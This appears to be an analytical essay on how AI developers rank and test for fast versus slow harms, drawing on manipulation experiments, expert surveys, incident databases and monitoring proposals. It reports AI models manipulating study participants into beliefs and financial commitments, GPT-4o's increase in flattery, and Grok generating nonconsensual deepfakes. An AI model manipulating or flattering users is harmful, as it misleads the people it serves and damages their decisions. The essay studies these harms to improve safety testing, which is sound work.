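Two leading companies considered much the same capability in the same year and reached opposite decisions. A company that cares about the speed of harm can evidently still test for manipulation. The EU's Code goes further by making harmful manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must always assess, however slow the harm.

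These commitments answer only part of the charge. Google DeepMind's level covers deliberate use of a model to manipulate others, but not people becoming dependent on a chatbot that is used as intended, and the framework has no level for lost skills. The Code's first draft listed large-scale discrimination, but the final list of four risks omits it, so developers have to identify that risk for themselves.

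### What short trials can measure

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies by Google DeepMind with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers first recorded each person's attitude to a topic. They then randomly assigned people to get information without any AI, talk to a model with explicit instructions to manipulate them, or talk to a model without such explicit instructions. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and gave people a chance to act on them, for example by committing money.

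*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested manipulation in finance, public policy and health. In the finance tests, participants made simulated investments, and the health tests measured which dietary supplements they preferred. It found that manipulation worked best in finance and least well in health. A model's success in one area didn't predict its success in another, so a developer that tested only health questions might wrongly conclude that its model was harmless.

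The weak result for health may be partly due to the comparison group, who read cards. The researchers presented these as reviews from focus groups for the health topics and as analysts' views or search results for the others. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which left the AI less room to outperform them.

On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit money even though their beliefs strengthened less, so a test that measured only beliefs would have missed the effect on their actions.

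The studies show that a developer can measure some kinds of manipulation in a short trial, and Google DeepMind has used these methods to test its model Gemini 3 Pro. That weakens the usual excuse for not testing for manipulation until after release. But the studies show very little about lasting damage. The researchers measured people's attitudes shortly after the conversation, and King warns that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it. The researchers also rightly debriefed the participants, and once people know that a model was trying to manipulate them, nobody can find out how long the effect would otherwise have lasted.

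Manipulation can do lasting damage, however, even when its effect on a person's beliefs is brief. Someone who believes a false claim for one afternoon can still move her pension into a worthless fund. This kind of manipulation is fast, so it is a mistake to group all manipulation with the slow harms, as the charge does.

Testing for loss of skill requires a longer trial with at least three measurements. Suppose 400 apprentice electricians learn to find faults, and half of them use an AI assistant for six months.

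| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score at six months, assistant allowed | 85 | 70 |
| Score the next day, assistant removed | 60 | 70 |
| Score after three more months of practice, no assistant | 69 | 71 |

The assistant looks helpful in the first row, but the second suggests that it damaged the apprentices' training. Only the third shows that most of the damage was temporary. A study that stops when the researchers take the AI away can therefore show that people learned less, but not that they can't later learn what they missed. Similarly, a survey that finds that a chatbot's heaviest users are lonelier can't show by itself whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people use it more.

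### How experts rank these harms

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 specialists, gives some idea of how experts compare slow harms with fast ones. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks over the following five years.

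The experts took damage to public trust seriously. When they chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 per cent the concentration of power, and 22.1 per cent large-scale disinformation and influence. The loss of a shared sense of reality tied with dangerous AI capabilities at 21.6 per cent.

Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth by severity. The study suggests two explanations. Experts may have worried more about well-publicized risks outside their own field, since everyone could choose from all 24 risks but rated severity only for the risks they knew about. Or they may have cared about something the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

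The scale itself gives some support to the second explanation. It covers ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss, privacy and damage to democracy, but has no heading for lost skills or emotional dependence. An expert who thought AI would leave millions of people unable to write a letter had no obvious place to record it. The study also acknowledges that people may find it easier to imagine a severe security failure than a severe gradual change. In addition, a harm that takes fifteen years would do only part of its damage within the five-year period.

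The experts also rated the risks assuming that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Five risks still had a greater than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12 per cent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 per cent), environmental harm (12 per cent), inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), and the concentration of power (11 per cent). The last three would probably develop over years, so the experts apparently don't assume that slow harms are easy to correct.

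All of this is opinion, and none of it shows that AI has caused lasting harm. The experts weren't selected for accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the rankings are some evidence against treating speed as a substitute for importance.

### The defence of postponing slow harms

Short tests detect slow effects badly. Suppose a writing assistant lowers its users' unaided scores on a writing test by 0.2 points a month. Scores have a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, of 15 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of *δ* points, researchers need roughly

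16 × (15/*δ*)²

people in each of two groups, one with the assistant and one without.

| Length of trial | Loss in points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.05 | 1,440,000 |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 2,500 |
| 2 years | 4.8 | About 160 |

After six years the loss would be more than 14 points, which is serious, but no test in the week before release could realistically detect it. The probability *d* that the test detects the danger, in the formula *d* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, is therefore close to zero. A developer that spent the week on this test would learn nothing and have less time to test for help with pathogens. Delaying the release for two years would give a useful answer, but the delay would be a huge loss for everyone who would have benefited from the assistant.

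The effects also depend on how people use a system. If one pupil asks a chatbot to explain a step she doesn't understand, while her brother has the same chatbot do all his homework, only he is likely to fall behind. A laboratory can test both kinds of use without learning how common each will be. Hugging Face argues that persuasion depends so much on context that nobody can meaningfully evaluate it by examining the model alone. Google DeepMind's results partly support this, since they varied by topic and country, but they also show that researchers can learn something by studying people and the model together.

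Finally, other measures may fit these harms better than testing a model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that technical safeguards in a model can't resolve structural problems such as the concentration of power, and points to competition policy and protections for workers instead. If three companies controlled nearly all AI services, testing their models for longer wouldn't reduce that control. Similarly, a school can protect its pupils' skills by holding exams without AI, whatever the developer learned from testing before release.

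These are good reasons to postpone measuring lost skills and damage to institutions. They are much weaker reasons to postpone measuring manipulation within a conversation, because researchers have already found ways to measure that in a short trial.

### Whether anybody is watching

Postponing a test is safe only if somebody looks for the harm later. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for risks whose effects build up over time. According to the report, such effects are already accumulating in employment and education. But its assessment of 24 countries suggests that many lack the systems this monitoring needs. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, have fairly stable arrangements for tasks such as reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

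Even those seven might miss a slow harm. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury or loss of property. A doctor can report that a chatbot told someone to take a dangerous dose, but if a million people each get slightly worse at arithmetic, there is no single event to report. Incident reporting can therefore have the same bias towards visible events that critics find in testing.

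A missing monitor also changes the calculation that justified postponement. Suppose a slow harm would cost $40 billion if nobody responded, and people could prevent or repair 90 per cent of it if somebody noticed in time. With reliable monitoring, the remaining loss is $4 billion. If there is a one-in-four chance that anyone is monitoring, the average loss is $31 billion (0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 40). The effective value of *r* is then 22.5 per cent, so a developer that ranks the harm low because 90 per cent of it is correctable in theory has used the wrong figure.

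OpenAI prefers to rely on monitoring for manipulation. But the Preparedness Framework sets no level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to add safeguards or hold back a model. The company could find a worrying trend and still have no rule for how to respond.

Monitoring works best on sudden changes, such as the increase in flattery that OpenAI's staff noticed within days of the GPT-4o update. If each new version had made users only slightly more dependent than the last, staff would have had no sudden change to notice.

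The evidence is also divided between organizations. A developer can see that a pupil asks its chatbot for help every evening, but not how she does in an exam without it. Her school has the exam results but doesn't know how often she uses the chatbot at home. Both could monitor carefully for years without discovering that her use of the chatbot had affected her results.

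## Ways to apply the criteria to both fast and slow harms

Postponing a test safely requires more than a promise to watch for problems. Several published rules cover both fast and slow harms. Each has gaps, but a developer could combine parts of them into a better rule.

### Four situations and four responses

The World Internet Conference separates a risk's urgency from its potential consequences. Urgency includes how often the harm already occurs, how fast it happens, and how much time is left to intervene. Combining urgency and consequences gives four situations.

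| | Localized consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **High urgency** | Rapid response | Safeguards before deployment |
| **Low urgency** | Routine management | Long-term monitoring |

Rapid response suits harms that spread quickly but do limited damage each time, such as a wave of fake parcel-delivery messages. Phone companies and banks share reports, block the messages and warn customers. Long-term monitoring is for effects that build up across a society, such as changes in who gets hired. Governments track these effects by occupation and population group, and adjust training and teaching as they learn more.

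If a harm is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for the dangerous capability before deployment and may restrict or postpone the release. They also keep the means to take over or shut down the system after release. Routine management is enough for mistakes such as a shop's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, which staff correct when a customer complains. The risk would need reassessing if an emergency clinic started using the same chatbot.

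The World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds, so two governments could reasonably put the same risk in different situations. It recommends long-term monitoring for gradual harms when the window for intervention is "relatively long", but gives no method for checking whether it is. A slow harm with a short window is hard to place because it is urgent when judged by its window but not by its speed.

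Three changes would help the criteria apply to both fast and slow harms: weighting the criteria instead of treating them as pass-or-fail requirements, comparing the time needed to respond with the time left before the harm becomes irreversible, and setting conditions for postponing a test.

### Weights instead of gates

Using speed and irreversibility as a pass/fail requirement can exclude a slow harm even if its expected loss is large. Treating them as weights keeps the harm on the list, where it is ranked against the others.

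Canadian government departments already use weighted scores to assess software that makes or supports administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A decision's reversibility and duration count toward impact, one of six risk areas. The total score puts the project in one of four levels, and higher levels require more safeguards. An earlier version described the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and the highest as "irreversible and perpetual".

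Adding up points can give a permanent harm too little weight. The questions on impact are worth at most 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions on data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31 per cent, which is only Level II, or "moderate impact". A real system would score some points elsewhere, but could still be rated too low. Staff who don't know an answer must also choose the lowest-scoring option, so a decision looks safer when they don't know whether it is reversible.

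The formula *d* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* avoids the first problem because it multiplies the factors instead of adding them. A developer can avoid the second by assuming that *r* is low until there is evidence that people can repair the harm.

### The point of no return

Whether people can detect a harm and respond before it becomes irreversible matters more than how fast it develops. Similarly, under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, a company that can't address all its effects on human rights at once should begin with the most severe, or those "where delayed response would make them irremediable". These can include harms that take decades to develop.

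Suppose the engineers who check bridge designs start to rely on AI. In 20 years, everyone who learned to work without it will have retired, and nobody will be able to teach the skill. Training a new engineer takes 8 years. If a long software failure reveals the problem in year 15, the first new engineers would qualify in year 23, three years too late. If a yearly test without the software shows a decline in year 3, the replacements can qualify in year 11. The skill disappears at the same rate in both cases, but only the yearly test reveals the loss early enough to train replacements.

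In reality, nobody would know the deadline so exactly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving a margin of safety for such uncertainty. If estimates of the deadline ranged from 10 to 20 years, a careful planner would use 10, and by that deadline even the engineers' yearly test would reveal the problem a year too late.

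### Conditions for postponing a test

A developer should leave a harm until after release only if it can meet four conditions:

- Somebody has measured a baseline before the release.
- A named person or organization is responsible for monitoring.
- Everyone involved has agreed how large a change will trigger action.
- Somebody has the power to withdraw the system, and its users can manage without it.

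These resemble the conditions that the New Zealand Supreme Court (2014) considered in a case about salmon farms. The experts agreed that they lacked baseline information about water quality, and objectors argued that this made it wrong to approve the farms. But the company couldn't install any structures until the local council approved a baseline report. It then had to start with a limited amount of feed, and could increase it only after at least three years of good results at the current maximum. An independent person had to report on the water every year. If pollution exceeded the agreed standards, the company had to cut the feed or, in serious cases, remove fish.

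The court upheld the approval. It stressed that there must first be adequate evidence that monitoring and adjustment will work, and quoted Preston's remark that this approach is not "suck it and see". It added that even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species might rule the approach out, while a larger risk of a less serious harm might not.

The trigger has to leave time for the response. If recovery becomes impossible after a loss of *K*, the loss grows by *g* a year, measurements are *m* years apart and a response takes *R* years, action should start at a loss no greater than

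*K* − *g* × (*m* + *R*).

Suppose pupils who use an AI tutor lose 2 points a year on an unaided maths test, and the loss becomes permanent at 12 points. If the test is yearly and changing the lessons takes 3 years, the trigger for changing them should be a loss of at most 4 points. With a trigger of 8, the loss could reach 16 before the new lessons were in place.

### Five harms under the plain and amended rules

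The amendments change how the plain rule, which puts fast or irreversible harms first, treats four of the five harms below.

| Harm | Plain rule | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic misuse | Test first | Test first |
| Open-weight release | Depends on the later harm | Test first for any serious misuse |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Test first | Postpone if the model is hosted and the conditions hold |
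| Dependence on companion chatbots | Postpone | Test replies to users in crisis; postpone the rest if the conditions hold |
| Loss of professional skill | Postpone | Measure skills before release, then monitor |

Epidemic misuse stays first because the first sign of trouble might be patients in hospital, which is too late for any trigger to help.

Publishing a model's weights moves up in the testing order because a developer can't withdraw them afterwards, and so can't meet the fourth condition. Serious deliberate misuse therefore needs testing before release, even if the damage would build up slowly. Under the plain rule, a tester would look at how fast and repairable each later harm would be, and might postpone testing for some of them.

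Voice-cloning fraud moves down the list, although the plain rule puts it first because a victim can lose money within minutes. A test would mostly confirm that AI can imitate a voice, which is already well known. According to the World Internet Conference, the FBI has recorded campaigns since April 2025 in which criminals used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials. Police and banks can use earlier fraud figures as a baseline, and the provider of a hosted model can block the criminals' accounts. Some victims will never recover their money, so the provider should still require proof that speakers have agreed to have their voices copied. If a developer publishes the model's weights instead, voice-cloning fraud returns to the top of the list.

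Dependence on companion chatbots can cause both fast and slow harms. A bad reply to someone who mentions suicide could be fatal, and a developer can check how a chatbot replies in a few days, so that test belongs before release. It takes much longer to learn whether people gradually see less of their friends. The developer can postpone that question, but only after it has surveyed a sample of future users about their social lives and arranged for someone to survey them again.

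Loss of professional skill moves up the testing order because once everyone uses the system, there is no unaided baseline left to compare against. The World Internet Conference cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in which an AI tutor that could give direct answers improved their practice scores. After the researchers removed it, the students scored about 17 per cent lower in exams than those who had never used AI. This doesn't show that qualified professionals would lose skills, or that the loss would last, but it is a good reason to measure unaided performance first.

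### What existing instruments can monitor

Incident databases are the most obvious place to look for harms after release. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the two best known, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events", so a gradual harm could qualify. But the OECD builds its records from groups of news articles about the same event, and a slow loss of skill rarely makes the news.

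*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that its records probably undercount dependence and subtle persuasion for this reason. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) says that the AI Incident Database has a separate category, "issues", for harms that nobody has yet observed. Researchers could use an entry there as a warning about a slow harm, but not as a measurement of it.

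The number of reports is also a poor trigger. The OECD's monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The World Internet Conference warns that changes in news coverage and collection methods can affect these totals. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that media-based counts over-represent large, English-speaking developers and users of AI.

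Assessing incidents one at a time can also hide their combined effect. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 nonconsensual deepfake images an hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but millions together would rate 4 or 5. California's AI safety law, SB 53, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. European rules require financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. AI regulators could copy this rule, although it would still miss harms that nobody reports.

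Longitudinal studies, which take repeated measurements over time, can detect slow changes that incident databases miss because no one reports an event. For example, the World Internet Conference cites Bank of Korea research that found 285,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 in work in June 2026 than four years earlier. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs, while employment of people in their fifties in those industries grew. The study couldn't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in hiring.

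Developers' usage data can reveal problems that neither journalists nor statisticians would see. *Designing escalation criteria* cites OpenAI's figure of about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed to these problems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse incidents if the records stay inside the company.

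Laws can require developers to share some of this information, and the EU already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists what mandatory reporting should cover as an unsettled question. It also notes that collecting reports doesn't reduce risk by itself, since someone still has to analyse them and act on them.

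### The objection that the amended rule lets everything in

Nearly any product might have an undiscovered point of no return. Without gates to exclude far-fetched risks, a developer could end up listing hundreds of harms, with conditions to meet for each.

A long list of harms is manageable if the harms are ranked. The United Nations' principles treat severity as relative to the other harms a company has identified, so some harms always come before others. Smaller harms can also get less work. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, Canadian projects at the lowest level don't need peer review, while projects at the next two levels need review by at least one expert. An AI developer could similarly require all four conditions only for harms with an expected loss above, say, $50 million.

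The objection still has some force, because the developer would choose the cut-off and estimate the losses. It could lower its estimate for an inconvenient harm to below $50 million. Publishing the estimates would let outsiders challenge them, as they can in Canada, where departments must publish their completed assessments.

### The objection that it spreads testers too thin

Testing for slow harms could also take time from the few people able to test for the worst harms. Suppose a team has 100 days of testing and plans to spend 60 on biology and 40 on voice cloning. If it leaves most of the voice cloning work until after release, it might need only 5 days for it beforehand and could spend the other 35 on more urgent tests. But measuring engineers' or pupils' skills takes examiners and statisticians rather than biologists, so it may not reduce the time available for biology tests.

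But somebody has to pay the examiners. Few countries have stable arrangements even for reporting incidents, so many developers won't find a suitable monitor ready to take over. A large company could pay a university to do the work, while a small one might have to limit its release.

If a developer can't afford both the biology tests and baseline tests of pupils, the biology tests should come first. The developer could still release an AI tutor in a randomly chosen half of a district's schools and leave the others without it for two years. Examiners could then compare the two groups, even without the baseline.
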